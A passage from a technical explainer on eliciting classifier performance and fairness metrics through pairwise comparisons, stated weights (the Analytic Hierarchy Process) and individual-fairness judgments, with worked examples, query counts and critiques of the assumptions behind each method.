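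The 2018 paper runs the same search over an angle instead of a threshold. It represents the two weights as the direction of an arrow, which ranges from 0 degrees, where only true positives count, to 90 degrees, where only true negatives count. If true positives weigh four times as much as true negatives, the angle is about 14 degrees. With two classes, the angle and the threshold are interchangeable, but the angle also extends to problems with more classes, where a single threshold no longer describes the classifier.

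### If the metric is not linear

In a linear metric, the hundredth missed cancer counts as much as the first. A hospital that could cope with a few missed cancers but not with many would have a nonlinear metric.

Many such cases still have a single peak. Hiranandani and colleagues prove this for any metric that rises with both true positives and true negatives and is quasiconcave, which means that a mixture of two classifiers is never worse than the worse of the two. The search then still finds the person's favourite classifier. But the ratio it returns is only the rate at which the person would trade one error for the other at that point. A hospital might accept four false alarms to avoid one missed cancer when it misses few cancers, but ten when it misses many.

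For metrics that are ratios, such as the F-measure, the paper adds a second search, this time for the worst classifier, which roughly doubles the number of questions. In this search, the person has to compare classifiers that predict cancer for the patients least likely to have it. A computer then looks for a formula that fits both the best and the worst point, which requires no further questions.

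The procedure can recover badly wrong weights even when the resulting metric works. In a test on a dataset of 19,020 records, a simulated oracle used a ratio whose numerator gave true positives a weight of 0.8 and true negatives a weight of 0.2. The procedure returned 0.23 and 0.77. The two metrics still gave roughly proportional values for the classifiers in the test, because different ratios can behave alike over the limited range of results that real classifiers achieve. An elicited ratio metric may therefore be good enough to rank classifiers, but its weights are poor evidence of what the person cares about.

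### Wrong answers and small samples

The guarantees hold if answers are wrong only when the two options are nearly equal in value, meaning |φ(h₁) − φ(h₂)| < ε_Ω for a fixed margin ε_Ω.

For two classes, Hiranandani and colleagues show that the error in the recovered weights is at most √2·ε plus a term proportional to √ε_Ω. The first term comes from stopping the search early. Asking more questions reduces it but doesn't reduce the second term.

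The square root reflects how flat the curve is near its peak. In the worked example, a threshold 0.01 away from the best one lowers φ by only 0.00005. Suppose the doctor cannot reliably notice differences in φ below 0.001, which is equivalent to five false alarms per thousand patients. Every threshold within about 0.045 of the best one then looks just as good to the doctor. The search could therefore return any a₀ from 0.155 to 0.245, which means a cost ratio between 3.1 and 5.4. To halve the range of a₀, the doctor would have to notice differences in φ a quarter as large.

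An error outside the noise model does more damage, because the search never goes back to an interval it has dropped. Suppose the doctor misreads the second query in the first round and picks 0.5 over 0.25. The program keeps the interval from 0.25 to 0.75, which does not contain 0.2. Even if every later answer is correct, the search closes in on 0.25 and reports 0.266, a ratio of 2.8 instead of 4. *Multiclass Performance Metric Elicitation* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, 2019) suggests repeating each query and taking the majority answer if the oracle is right only with some probability. Asking each question three times would raise the total from 20 to 60.

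Small datasets cause a similar problem even with a perfect oracle. The smooth curve becomes a staircase, because moving the threshold changes the confusion matrix only when it passes another patient's score. Ali and colleagues prepared about 10,000 thresholds, but their test data contained only about 350 patients, so they could show at most about 350 different confusion matrices.

Small bumps in the staircase can also produce answers that would be impossible if the score had a single peak, such as preferring both 0 and 0.5 to 0.25. In that case, the 2018 algorithm treats the score as rising across the three thresholds. In the version that Ali and colleagues print, the program keeps the lower half as soon as the person prefers the lowest threshold to the next one. The same answers can therefore lead to different weights, depending on a rule that the person doesn't see.

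Hiranandani tested how much this matters with 28 simulated metrics and two real datasets. A tolerance of 0.02 radians, about one degree, was too strict for both datasets, because the search got stuck at the nearest confusion matrix that the data allowed. On the larger dataset, with 19,020 records, the search recovered all 28 metrics to within 0.11 radians. For someone whose true ratio is 4, an error of that size allows any answer between about 2.7 and 7.4.

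### More than two classes

With k classes, the task is to find the relative weights of the q = k² − k kinds of error, so there are six weights for three types of tumour and twelve for four.

The two-class search is enough if only the share of correct predictions in each class matters, and not which wrong class the classifier picks. The program takes the first class as a reference and compares it with each of the others, using classifiers that predict only those two classes. Each comparison gives one ratio. In Hiranandani and colleagues' simulations, this took 56 queries for three classes and 84 for four, at a tolerance of 0.01.

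The earlier argument fails if the kind of error matters too. In the two-class problem, the set of achievable results has a smoothly curved edge, and each metric has one best point on it. With more classes, the edge can have flat parts. A metric that is constant along a flat part has many best points, so the point the oracle prefers no longer identifies the weights.

The solution is to ask the oracle only about a sphere inside the achievable set, since a sphere has a known, convenient shape. The achievable set is convex because a developer can toss a coin for each case to choose between any two classifiers, which produces error rates between those of the two. The set also contains the error rates of the classifier that guesses each class with equal probability. As long as the data carry some information about the classes, a sphere around that point fits inside the set, so every combination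 of error rates in the sphere is achievable. A developer can calculate the sphere's size from the data before asking the oracle any questions.

On a sphere, every linear metric has exactly one best point. Give each error a negative weight, so that a higher score is better, and scale the list of weights a so that its squares add up to 1. If o is the centre and ρ the radius, the best point is

z = o + ρa

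The best point on the sphere lies a distance ρ from random guessing in the direction of the weights, because moving that way reduces the worst errors most. Different weights give different best points, so finding the point the oracle likes most reveals the weights.

With two classes, the sphere is a circle. If its radius is 0.2 and someone gives the false negative rate four times the weight of the false positive rate, the scaled weights are −0.97 and −0.24, and the best point has a false negative rate of 31% and a false positive rate of 45%. Such a classifier would be too inaccurate to diagnose cancer. The mathematics relies on the sphere, but the person has to choose between classifiers that are only somewhat better than guessing, and preferences among bad options may be a poor guide to preferences among good ones.

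The best point now depends on the weights and the sphere, not on a threshold. Hiranandani and colleagues note in their 2020 fairness paper that errors in estimating probabilities therefore do no harm as long as the whole sphere is achievable. The model that understates risk is then no longer a problem.

The 2020 paper also uses rates within each true class instead of shares of all cases, which changes what the weights mean. Suppose 10% of patients have cancer and a doctor thinks one missed cancer is as bad as four false alarms. Among 100 patients, a false negative rate of 100% means 10 missed cancers, which are as bad as 40 false alarms, while a false positive rate of 100% means 90 false alarms. The doctor's weight on the false negative rate is less than half the weight on the false positive rate. Anyone who read those weights as the harm of a single error would wrongly conclude that the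 doctor minded false alarms more.

### Searching angle by angle

A direction in q dimensions takes q − 1 angles to describe, as a point on the globe takes a latitude and a longitude. The routine fixes all the angles but one and runs the same search on that one, with five points and four queries per round. It then moves on to the next angle. After the last angle it starts again from the first, because the best value of one angle can depend on the others. The curvature of the sphere ensures that these passes approach the single best point without getting stuck elsewhere.

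In the multiclass paper's simulations, two passes through the angles were enough at a tolerance of 0.01. With three classes there are five angles, and each search takes eight rounds of four queries, so two passes take 320 queries. With four classes, two passes take 704. In the examples the paper reports, the recovered weights were within about 0.01 of the true ones.

In general, the routine needs O(q log 1/ε) queries. This number grows only logarithmically with precision, but it grows with the square of the number of classes, because q does. With the 2020 paper's four passes and tolerance of 0.001, five classes require more than 3,200 queries. A doctor who spent ten seconds on each would need about nine hours, and that covers only the error weights, before any queries about fairness.

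The paper bounds the distance between the true and recovered weights by O(√q·(ε + √(ε_Ω/ρ))), where the noise term now depends on the sphere's radius ρ. A point on the sphere at a small angle δ from the best one scores lower by about ρδ²/2, so the oracle may confuse the two whenever δ is below √(2ε_Ω/ρ). Reducing the radius to a quarter doubles this angle. When the data contain little information about the classes, only a small sphere fits, so all the options on it have similar scores and the recovered weights are less certain.

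### Adding money and time

Bhateja and colleagues use the same search to find the weights of price and speed. They build on the simpler multiclass method, in which only the share of correct predictions in each class matters. They take accuracy on the first class as the reference and run one binary search for each other item in the metric, which can be accuracy on another class or an extra attribute. The number of queries therefore grows in proportion to the number of items. With three classes and three extra attributes, they ran five searches and used 200 queries.

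For an extra attribute such as price or speed, the search replaces the threshold with a curve that shows the best price or speed available at each level of accuracy. If a hospital would pay a certain amount for one more percentage point of accuracy, it will prefer the model on the curve where the next percentage point costs exactly that amount. Each exchange rate has its own best model on the curve, so the program can find the hospital's rate by finding the model it prefers.

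The method requires this curve to be known in advance. In their synthetic data, Bhateja and colleagues made the curve a quarter of an ellipse so that every possible exchange rate would occur somewhere on it. A hospital choosing among five products on the market has only five points rather than a curve. Bhateja and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm would not work if its questions were limited to models that exist, and they suggest a different search for cases where the curve is unknown but always slopes the same way.

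It also assumes that each extra unit of an attribute is worth the same. That may be reasonable for money over a small range, but Bhateja and colleagues give the length of a chatbot's answers as a counterexample. Longer answers are often clearer up to a point and then become tedious, so a single weight can't describe how people value length.

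## Finding the weight of gaps between groups and the trade-off

To elicit a fairness metric, a program has to find the gap weights and the trade-off weight as well as the error weights. In their 2020 fairness paper, Hiranandani and colleagues do this by running the linear search several times on different kinds of classifier. For any number of classes and groups, their metric is

Ψ = (1 − λ)·⟨a, r⟩ + λ·Σ ⟨b_uv, |r_u − r_v|⟩

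Here r lists the classifier's overall error rates, r_u and r_v list the same rates within groups u and v, and the sum covers every pair of groups. Angle brackets mean "multiply each rate by its weight and add the results". A lower Ψ is better.

The paper fixes the scale of each set of weights because only the proportions within a set matter. With two groups, the squares of the error weights add up to 1, and so do the squares of the gap weights. Otherwise, λ would have no definite meaning, since doubling the gap weights would have the same effect as raising λ.

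Take an oracle with error weights of 0.6 for false positives and 0.8 for false negatives, gap weights of 0.8 and 0.6, and a λ of 0.3. This oracle compares two classifiers, X and Y:

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Overall false positive rate | 10% | 14% |
| Overall false negative rate | 20% | 24% |
| Gap in each rate | 10 points | 2 points |
| Cost of errors, ⟨a, r⟩ | 0.220 | 0.276 |
| Cost of gaps | 0.140 | 0.028 |
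| Total, 0.7 × errors + 0.3 × gaps | 0.196 | 0.202 |

The oracle narrowly prefers X, because Y's smaller gaps don't make up for its extra errors. If λ were above one third, the oracle would prefer Y. A developer who gave all errors and gaps equal weight and set λ to 0.5 would choose Y, which is the wrong classifier for this oracle.

### Making the metric linear

The linear search works only on a weighted sum of rates, and the metric isn't one because its gap terms contain absolute values. Raising group A's false positive rate narrows the gap if group B's rate is higher and widens it if group B's rate is lower. But if A's rate is higher than B's in every classifier the oracle sees, the gap is A's rate minus B's, and the metric is linear for those classifiers. Hiranandani and colleagues choose their queries so that this holds.

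The method assumes that each group can have its own classifier, so the program can set each group's rates independently. The rates come from a sphere around those of random guessing, as in the multiclass method, but the sphere has to be achievable for every group. The group whose outcomes are hardest to predict therefore limits the sphere's size.

To find the error weights, the program gives all groups the same rates. Every gap is then zero, and the cost is (1 − λ)·⟨a, r⟩. The unknown factor 1 − λ multiplies every cost, so it doesn't affect which classifier the oracle prefers. The linear search therefore returns the error weights. In the example, with a sphere of radius 0.2, the classifier the oracle prefers has a false positive rate of 38% and a false negative rate of 34% in both groups.

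### Labelling one group alike

To find the gap weights, the program gives everyone in group B the same label and varies only group A's rates. Suppose it labels all of group B negative, which in lending would mean rejecting every applicant in that group. Group B then has a false positive rate of 0% and a false negative rate of 100%. Group A's false positive rate must be higher than B's and its false negative rate lower, which fixes the direction of both gaps.

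If each group contains half of the truly positive people and half of the truly negative people, the example oracle's cost becomes

Ψ = 0.45·FPR_A + 0.10·FNR_A + a constant

The 0.45 is the sum of 0.21 for the errors themselves (0.7 × 0.6, halved because group A has only half of the negatives) and 0.24 for the wider gap (0.3 × 0.8). The 0.10 is 0.28 for the errors minus 0.18 for the narrower gap, because raising group A's false negative rate brings it closer to group B's.

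The search recovers only the ratio of these two numbers, 4.5, which isn't enough to determine two gap weights. The program therefore repeats it with everyone in group B labelled positive, which reverses the direction of both gaps:

Ψ = −0.03·FPR_A + 0.46·FNR_A + a constant

The first number is now negative. The oracle would rather have slightly more false positives in group A, because group B's false positive rate is 100% and it cares more about narrowing the gap than about the extra errors. The original linear search was designed for cases where more errors are always worse, so Hiranandani and colleagues extended it to negative weights. The extended version starts with one extra query per rate to find the sign of that rate's weight.

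The program already knows the error weights and the make-up of the groups. If β stands for the gap weights multiplied by λ/(1 − λ), the two searches give two equations:

(0.3 + β₁)/(0.4 − β₂) = 4.5

(0.3 − β₁)/(0.4 + β₂) = −0.065

The solution is β₁ = 0.343 and β₂ = 0.257. Scaling these so that their squares add up to 1 gives 0.8 and 0.6, the oracle's gap weights.

With more groups, the program divides them into two sets. It labels everyone in one set alike and varies the rates in the other set, keeping them the same for every group in that set. Groups in the same set have no gap between them, so each division gives only the sum of the gap weights for the pairs it separates. With three groups, separating group 3 from the others gives b₁₃ + b₂₃, separating group 2 gives b₁₂ + b₂₃, and separating group 1 gives b₁₂ + b₁₃. If these sums for one kind of error are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, the individual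 weights are b₁₂ = 0.5, b₁₃ = 0.3 and b₂₃ = 0.2. In general, m groups form m(m − 1)/2 pairs, and the program needs that many divisions to find their weights.

### Searching for the trade-off weight

To find λ, the program gives group A a classifier whose error rates are both at least as high as those of random guessing, and gives every other group a random classifier. Group A's rates are then never lower than the others', so the metric is again linear. Since the program has already estimated a and b, it can calculate which point in this region of error rates would be best for any candidate value of λ. The oracle compares the best points for different candidates and prefers those whose candidate is nearer to its own λ, so the program can find λ by binary search.

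In the example, this search is very sensitive to the oracle's errors. If the original sphere has a radius of 0.2, the largest sphere that fits in the worse-than-random region has a radius of 0.083. If λ were 0, the best point would have a false positive rate of 53.3% and a false negative rate of 51.7% for group A, and if λ were 1, the two rates would be swapped. The costs of all the candidates differ by at most 0.0006, roughly a tenth of the difference between X and Y. If the oracle can't reliably notice a difference of 0.001, the search could therefore return any λ from 0 to 1.

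This happens because this oracle's error weights and gap weights are similar. If they were identical, changing λ would not move the best point, and the paper excludes that case. If an oracle's error weights fell mostly on false negatives and its gap weights mostly on false positives, the best point would move much more as λ changed, which would make λ easier to find.

However, the program could calculate λ without this search. The square root of β₁² + β₂² is λ/(1 − λ), which here is 0.429, so λ is 0.3. The 2020 method discards this information when it rescales β. For the oracle who can't notice differences below 0.001, this calculation would give a λ between about 0.24 and 0.37, provided the error weights are right. That range is still wide, but far better than no information.

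### Guarantees and the number of questions

With k classes, m groups and q = k² − k kinds of error, the paper proves the following bounds, which leave out constant factors:

| Weights | Number of queries | Error in the result |
|---|---|---|
| Error weights a | q·log(1/ε) | √q·(ε + √(ε_Ω/ρ)) |
| Gap weights B | [m(m − 1)/2]·q·log(1/ε) | m·q·(ε + √(ε_Ω/ρ)) |
| Trade-off λ | log(1/ε) | ε + √(ε_Ω/ϱ) + √(m·q·(ε + √(ε_Ω/ρ))/ϱ) |

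As before, ε is the tolerance of the search, ε_Ω is the smallest difference in cost that the oracle can reliably notice, and ρ is the radius of the sphere. The smaller sphere in the search for λ has radius ϱ.

The last term for λ is there because errors in a and B have the same effect as wrong answers from the oracle. It contains a square root within a square root, so halving it by improving the oracle's answers would require the oracle to notice differences one sixteenth as large. The bound omits constants, so it can't be used to calculate a margin of error for a particular λ.

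The theorem also requires λ to be strictly between 0 and 1 and every error weight to be above zero, so it doesn't cover someone who is indifferent to gaps between groups or to one kind of error. If someone is indifferent to gaps, β is zero and there are no gap weights to recover.

The paper gives an exact formula for the number of queries. Each linear search takes 16(q − 1)·log₂(π/2ε) queries, because it makes four passes through the q − 1 angles with four queries per halving. The method needs one such search for the error weights and two for each pair of groups, plus 4·log₂(1/ε) queries for λ. At a tolerance of 0.001, the totals are:

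| Classes | Groups | Queries | Time at ten seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | about 550 | 1.5 hours |
| 2 | 3 | about 1,230 | 3.4 hours |
| 3 | 3 | about 6,000 | 17 hours |
| 5 | 5 | about 68,000 | 188 hours |

For two classes, most of these questions are unnecessary because there is only one angle, so the second, third and fourth passes repeat the first. With a single pass, a tolerance of 0.05 and λ calculated from β, about 65 questions would be enough for two groups. One person could answer that many in a sitting, but the estimate would be less precise and have no protection against a wrong answer.

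With more classes or groups, only a simpler metric reduces the number substantially. Hiranandani and colleagues point out that if the gap weights are the same for every pair of groups, a single division of the groups is enough. For three classes and three groups, this reduces the total from about 6,000 to 2,600. But such a metric can't represent, for example, the preferences of someone who cares more about gaps between black and white applicants than about other gaps.

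### What the simulations tested

For each combination of two to five classes and two to five groups, Hiranandani and colleagues generated 100 random metrics of the form Ψ and ran the procedure at a tolerance of 0.001, assuming a sphere of radius 0.2. The recovered weights were close to the true ones. Errors in a grew with the number of classes but not the number of groups, as expected, because the procedure estimates a from classifiers that treat all groups alike. Errors in B grew with both. Errors in λ grew only with the number of groups, and the paper suggests that errors in a and B may partly cancel out.

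They also tested whether the elicited metrics rank real classifiers correctly. The four datasets covered credit card default, income, wine and crime, and each had two or three classes and two or three groups. The groups were based on gender or race, except in the wine data, where they were red and white wines. For each dataset, they trained 100 classifiers, some with fairness constraints. They ranked these classifiers by each of 100 random oracle metrics, then compared each ranking with those from the elicited metric and several default metrics.

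One default metric gave all errors and gaps equal weight and set λ to 0.5. Others had weights in the right order but with random sizes, or used default values for some parts of the metric and elicited values for the rest. Two more included only errors or only gaps. The elicited metric reproduced the oracle's ranking almost perfectly on all four datasets, and the defaults did worse. On the crime data, some defaults identified the best classifiers well but ranked the rest poorly, which would matter little to someone who only wants the best one.

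These results show that small errors in the weights rarely change the ranking. The size of the advantage over the defaults is less informative because it depends on how the researchers generated the oracles. Real people's weights might be closer to equal than random weights are, and a default would then do better. Every oracle also followed the assumed formula, so the experiments couldn't show what happens when someone cares about something the formula leaves out.

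### Preferences the metric cannot express

The classifier in the two-group example has unequal selection rates but a fairness cost of zero for any gap weights. If a person objects to those selection rates, the weights the program returns can be badly misleading.

Suppose the person's actual metric is 0.4 × (0.6·FPR + 0.8·FNR) + 0.6 × the gap in selection rates, where lower is better. The original classifier selects 50% of group A and 32% of group B, and scores 0.220. An alternative that selects 20 people from each group, 16 of them correctly, scores 0.188. The person prefers the alternative, even though it misses most of the truly positive people in group A.

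The mistake begins with the error weights. The program gives both groups the same error rates, on the assumption that this removes any fairness concern. But the base rates are 50% and 20%, so the selection rates still differ, and they differ more as the classifier becomes more accurate. The person's dislike of that difference partly offsets their dislike of errors. As a result, the program estimates that they weigh the false negative rate 2.3 times as heavily as the false positive rate, when the true ratio is 1.3.

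Next, the program labels everyone in group B negative. The person now prefers classifiers that select fewer people from group A, since this brings the selection rates closer together. The program treats these answers as concern about error rates and returns gap weights of about 0.67 for false positives and 0.75 for false negatives. The person prefers the alternative classifier, but the finished metric ranks the original higher whatever the value of λ, because the original has the lower error cost and no gaps in error rates. A few more comparisons between realistic classifiers would probably expose the mistake, but the 2020 procedure doesn't include any.

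Similarly, the method cannot capture predictive parity, because groups with equal error rates but different base rates differ in precision. Hiranandani and colleagues planned to extend the method to ratios of rates and gaps, but a metric of that form would still not capture predictive parity if it compared groups only through gaps in their error rates.

The interface in *I think this is fair* offered participants six group fairness metrics, only three of which (equal opportunity, equal false positive rates and equalized odds) compare error rates. The others were demographic parity, the outcome test, which compares precision, and conditional statistical parity, which compares selection rates among people who share some characteristic, such as more than four years in a job. One participant chose conditional statistical parity, reasoning that applicants with the same job, credit history and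 savings should be treated alike, a view that no choice of a, b and λ can express.

The 2020 paper also says its metric is flexible enough to allow "reverse discrimination", since each pair of groups can have its own weights. This seems to overstate what the weights can do. They let someone treat a gap between groups 1 and 2 as worse than a gap between groups 1 and 3, but they don't specify which group in a pair should come out ahead.

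### Questions about classifiers nobody would use

Someone who answers these queries has to judge some very strange classifiers. In one comparison, both classifiers reject every applicant in group B, and the person chooses between error rates for group A. In another, group A gets a classifier that does worse than a coin toss. Hiranandani suggests in the 2021 thesis that groups of ethicists could act as the oracle for fairness. Many ethicists would presumably call both options in such a comparison unacceptable, and the procedure has no way to record that answer.

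The strangeness doesn't affect a simulated oracle, which applies the same formula to every classifier, but it matters for people because the method has to extrapolate from their answers. With a sphere of radius 0.2, the queries about gap weights involve gaps of 30 to 70 percentage points, whereas X and Y have gaps of 10 and 2 points. If a person's concern doesn't grow linearly with the size of the gap, weights based on large gaps may be wrong for the small ones a developer has to choose between.

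A company can collect many answers through A/B testing, by giving two versions of a system to different users and comparing how they respond. Hiranandani and colleagues recommend this in their quadratic paper because internet companies already run thousands of such tests a day, and because every query corresponds to a classifier that could exist. For the 2020 fairness queries, though, the company would have to deploy a system that gave everyone in one group the same output. Even for harmless queries, how much people use a product is a poor measure of whether they think it treats groups fairly.

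Hiranandani and colleagues use artificial classifiers because the queries then depend only on a sphere that all groups can achieve, and not on the details of a particular population. They say this lets an expert reuse the metric on other datasets where the trade-offs are the same.

That condition is stricter than it sounds, because the right weights on rates depend on the base rate. Someone who thinks one missed positive is as bad as four false alarms should weight the two error rates equally at a base rate of 20%. If the developer then uses this metric in a population with a base rate of 50%, equal weights imply that one missed positive is only as bad as one false alarm, so the metric no longer represents the person's unchanged values.

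The paper also acknowledges that the method doesn't address wrong or biased records of group membership. In the 2022 version of the quadratic paper, Hiranandani and colleagues add that any use of metric elicitation for fairness calls for caution, since failures could worsen harm to protected groups.

### The quadratic version

Quadratic metric elicitation squares each gap and also allows a weight on the product of two gaps. With two classes, a person can use that extra weight to say that it is worse for one group to do badly on both rates than for each group to do badly on one.

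The method relies on a curve being almost straight over a short distance. With two groups, the program gives group B a random classifier and varies group A's rates within a small sphere. When group A's classifier is also close to random, the gaps are close to zero and their squares are negligible, so the linear search finds the error weights. The program then repeats the search around points further away, where gaps matter more, and works out the gap weights from how the oracle's preferences change between points. With k classes, this takes k + 2 linear searches, and the program calculates λ from the results without another search.

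The curve is nearly straight only on a small sphere, but shrinking the sphere makes its classifiers harder to tell apart. For a sphere of radius ϱ, the error bound contains the term √(ϱ + ε_Ω/ϱ), which is smallest when ϱ equals √ε_Ω. For an oracle who can notice cost differences of 0.0001, that means a radius of 0.01. The classifiers in one search would then differ by at most two percentage points in any rate, and few people could have a firm preference between them.

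At a tolerance of 0.01, simulations of the quadratic method used 332 queries on average for two classes and two groups, and 2,127 for three of each. The 2020 formula gives about 380 and 4,100 at the same tolerance. The quadratic method's lower counts are not directly comparable with these, because it makes three passes instead of four, needs at most three queries per halving, and tracks only the share of correct predictions in each class, which for three classes means three rates instead of six. With all six, its own formula allows for as many as 10,000 queries. Hiranandani and colleagues prove that no other method could do much better without further assumptions about the metric.

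They also compared the two methods by how well each ranked real classifiers for simulated oracles with quadratic metrics, using gender as the group. The table shows Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between two rankings that equals 1 when they are identical:

| Metric used for ranking | Income data | Credit default data |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle's own error weights, no fairness term | 0.59 | 0.91 |
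| Equal weights on all errors and gaps | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Elicited with the 2020 method | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Elicited with the quadratic method | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The 2020 method did well even though its formula was wrong for these oracles, so the exact shape of the penalty may not matter much when choosing among existing classifiers. The equal-weight default did worse than the metric without fairness, but that metric had an advantage because it used the oracle's true error weights.

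The same value of λ means something different in each version, because squaring makes small gaps much smaller. A gap of 0.10, for example, becomes 0.01. If the oracle who compared X and Y squared the gaps but kept their weights in the same 4 to 3 proportion, the penalty for X's gaps would fall from 0.140 to 0.014, and the oracle would switch to Y only if λ were above 0.81 instead of above one third. Anyone who reports λ therefore has to say which formula it belongs to.

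Squared gaps can express demographic parity, but only if the groups have equal base rates. A group's selection rate is p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR, where p is its base rate, TPR its true positive rate and FPR its false positive rate. When p is the same for both groups, the gap in selection rates is p times the TPR gap plus (1 − p) times the FPR gap. Its square contains only squares and products of those two gaps, which a quadratic metric can include. For example, suppose both base rates are 50%, and group A's TPR is 10 points higher than group B's while its FPR is 10 points lower. The selection rates are then equal, and a quadratic metric can give the classifier a fairness penalty of zero, whereas the 2020 metric has to penalize at least one of the gaps.

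When base rates differ, the quadratic fairness metric can't express demographic parity either, because it still depends only on differences between the groups' rates. In principle, a quadratic function of all four group rates could express it. But the function's weights would depend on these groups' base rates, so a developer could not reuse the metric for a population with different base rates. In the simulations, eliciting a general quadratic metric with four rates took about 1,200 queries.

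## Other ways to obtain the preferences: stated weights, judgments about individuals, past decisions

Learning people's preferences by having them compare classifiers takes many questions, some about classifiers that nobody would use. Researchers have also tried asking people to state weights directly, asking them to judge particular individuals, and inferring preferences from their past decisions. These methods often recover something other than the weights in Ψ, so changing the method can change what the resulting metric measures.

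### Stated weights

In direct weighting, a person gives the least important criterion a score of 1 and says how many times as important each of the others is. Dividing each score by the total gives weights that add up to 1. This is quick, but the weights tend to change when the same person repeats the exercise. *Joint Optimization of AI Fairness and Utility* (Zhang, Bellamy and Varshney, 2020) cites a 2001 comparison by Bottomley and Doyle for this weakness and uses the Analytic Hierarchy Process instead. In that method, the person compares the importance of every pair of criteria, so some answers can be used to check others.

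Their example is a model that predicts who will repay a loan, trained on the 1,000 records of the German Credit dataset. The groups are applicants under 26 and older applicants. The lender earns $2,000 on each loan that a borrower repays and loses $10,000 on each default. The policy maker has to weigh three criteria:

- Utility is the average profit per applicant.
- Independence is the gap in selection rates, so a gap of zero means demographic parity.
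- Separation combines the gaps in false positive and true positive rates, with five times as much weight on the false positive gap.

Zhang and colleagues sampled 10,000 pairs of thresholds, one for each age group, and calculated the three measures for each pair. They discarded about half of the pairs because one group's selection rate was less than 80% of the other's, a limit they took from American employment guidelines. The policy maker can see from plots of the remaining pairs, for example, that the lender made a profit only when both thresholds were above about 80%, and that the most profitable pairs did not have the smallest gaps.

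The policy maker then rates the criteria in pairs on a scale from 1 to 9. The ratings need units, so each question compares a change of $100 in average profit with a change of 10 points in a fairness measure, or one fairness measure with the other. Suppose a policy maker rates utility 3 times as important as independence and 5 times as important as separation, and independence 2 times as important as separation. The ratings form a matrix:

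| | Utility | Independence | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Independence | 1/3 | 1 | 2 |
| Separation | 1/5 | 1/2 | 1 |

The weights are the eigenvector for the matrix's largest eigenvalue, scaled to add up to 1. With three criteria, the same weights can be found by multiplying the numbers in each row, taking the cube root, and dividing each result by their total. The cube roots are 2.47, 0.87 and 0.46, which give weights of about 0.65 for utility, 0.23 for independence and 0.12 for separation. This policy maker would give up about $35 of profit per applicant to narrow the gap in selection rates by 10 points, and about $19 for the same improvement in separation.

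The three ratings are slightly inconsistent. If utility is 3 times as important as independence, and independence is 2 times as important as separation, then utility should be 6 times as important as separation, not 5. The largest eigenvalue measures this inconsistency. It is exactly 3 for perfectly consistent ratings and 3.004 here. The usual inconsistency score is the excess over 3, halved and then divided by 0.58, the average for random ratings. Here the score is 0.003, far below the limit of 0.1. Above that limit, the policy maker has to rate the criteria again.

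If someone rates utility 9 times as important as independence and twice as important as separation, those ratings imply that separation is 4.5 times as important as independence. If the person then rated independence twice as important as separation, the score would be 0.48.

The check is fairly lenient. If the ratings of 3 and 2 stay fixed, any whole-number rating from 3 to 9 for utility against separation would pass, and the weight on utility could range from 0.59 to 0.71. The check also can't detect when someone misunderstands a criterion but rates it consistently.

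Once it has the weights, a program searches for the thresholds that give the best weighted total. Zhang and colleagues report the results for four sets of ratings:

| Priority | Weights (utility, independence, separation) | Profit per applicant | Gap in selection rates | Separation measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 0.82, 0.09, 0.09 | $130 | 6 points | 0.11 |
| Independence | 0.09, 0.82, 0.09 | $40 | 0 points | 0.14 |
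| Separation | 0.09, 0.09, 0.82 | −$250 | 8 points | 0 |
| Balanced | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | $110 | 1 point | 0.14 |

The balanced ratings reduced the gap in selection rates from 6 points to 1, at a cost of $20 per applicant. The policy maker in the worked example would narrowly prefer the first model to the balanced one.

These figures come from a test set of 200 applicants, about 38 of whom would be under 26, so a difference of 5 points amounts to about two people. A separation measure of zero is also weaker than equalized odds, because gaps in opposite directions can cancel. For example, the measure would be zero if older applicants had a false positive rate 2 points higher and a true positive rate 10 points higher.

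The weights can't go above 0.82 because the ratings stop at 9, so a person who cares about only one criterion can't express that. A larger problem is that Zhang and colleagues did not test the method with users. They expected people to have trouble understanding the two fairness measures and comparing them with profit, just as Ali and colleagues' participants had trouble quantifying errors. They suggest that asking people to compare complete options, which is essentially metric elicitation, might be more reliable.

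Stated weights are most useful when the criteria are few and already agreed on, and the policy maker understands the units. Asking for them takes three questions instead of the 65 needed for metric elicitation, and the criteria can include demographic parity, which the 2020 formula for metric elicitation can't express.

### Judgments about individuals

A person may not know how much weight to give a 10-point gap in false positive rates but still be sure that two particular applicants deserve the same treatment. Such judgments can serve as the similarity measure in individual fairness.

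The most ambitious approach tries to recover this measure as a distance between any two people. Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, relies on a "human fairness arbiter", a fair-minded person who knows the field. The arbiter answers two kinds of question. An easy one asks whether person A is more similar to B or to C. A hard one asks for the distance between two people as a number from 0 to 1, which few people are used to giving. Ilvento's method replaces most of the hard questions with easy ones:

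1. It picks one person as a reference.
2. It sorts everyone else by their distance from the reference, using only easy questions.
3. It asks for the numerical distance of the first and last person in the sorted list. If the two distances are nearly equal, everyone between them gets the same value. Otherwise it splits the list in half and repeats the step on each half.

For 1,000 applicants, this takes roughly 10,000 easy questions. The number of hard questions grows only with the logarithm of the number of applicants or with the precision required, so a few dozen might be enough.

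The program then estimates the distance between any two people as the difference between their distances from the reference. If B is 0.1 from the reference and C is 0.5, B and C must be at least 0.4 apart. Apart from a small rounding error, the estimate can be too low but never too high. Underestimating is safe because a classifier that follows the estimate treats people at least as similarly as the arbiter requires. But the estimate can be far below the true distance. Two people who are both 0.5 from the reference could be identical or as much as 1.0 apart, and the estimate is zero either way. Using several references and taking the largest estimate for each pair reduces this problem but requires more questions.

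The basic method assumes that the arbiter is consistent, doesn't change their mind and has no explicit biases. Ilvento also gives a version in which the arbiter can answer "too close to call". The mathematical guarantees don't address Ilvento's concern that comparing many people with the same reference could distort the arbiter's judgment.

In *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019) show a person two individuals, A and B, and offer four answers: the two must receive the same treatment, A must do at least as well as B, B must do at least as well as A, or there is no constraint. The algorithm then looks for the most accurate classifier that respects the answers, without trying to learn a distance between individuals. It allows the predicted probabilities for a constrained pair to differ by up to a margin γ.

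Unlike the gap weights in Ψ, the one-sided answers can express which of two people should be treated more favorably. For example, a person who thinks the police arrest black people too readily could require that a black defendant with several prior arrests be treated at least as well as a white defendant with slightly fewer.

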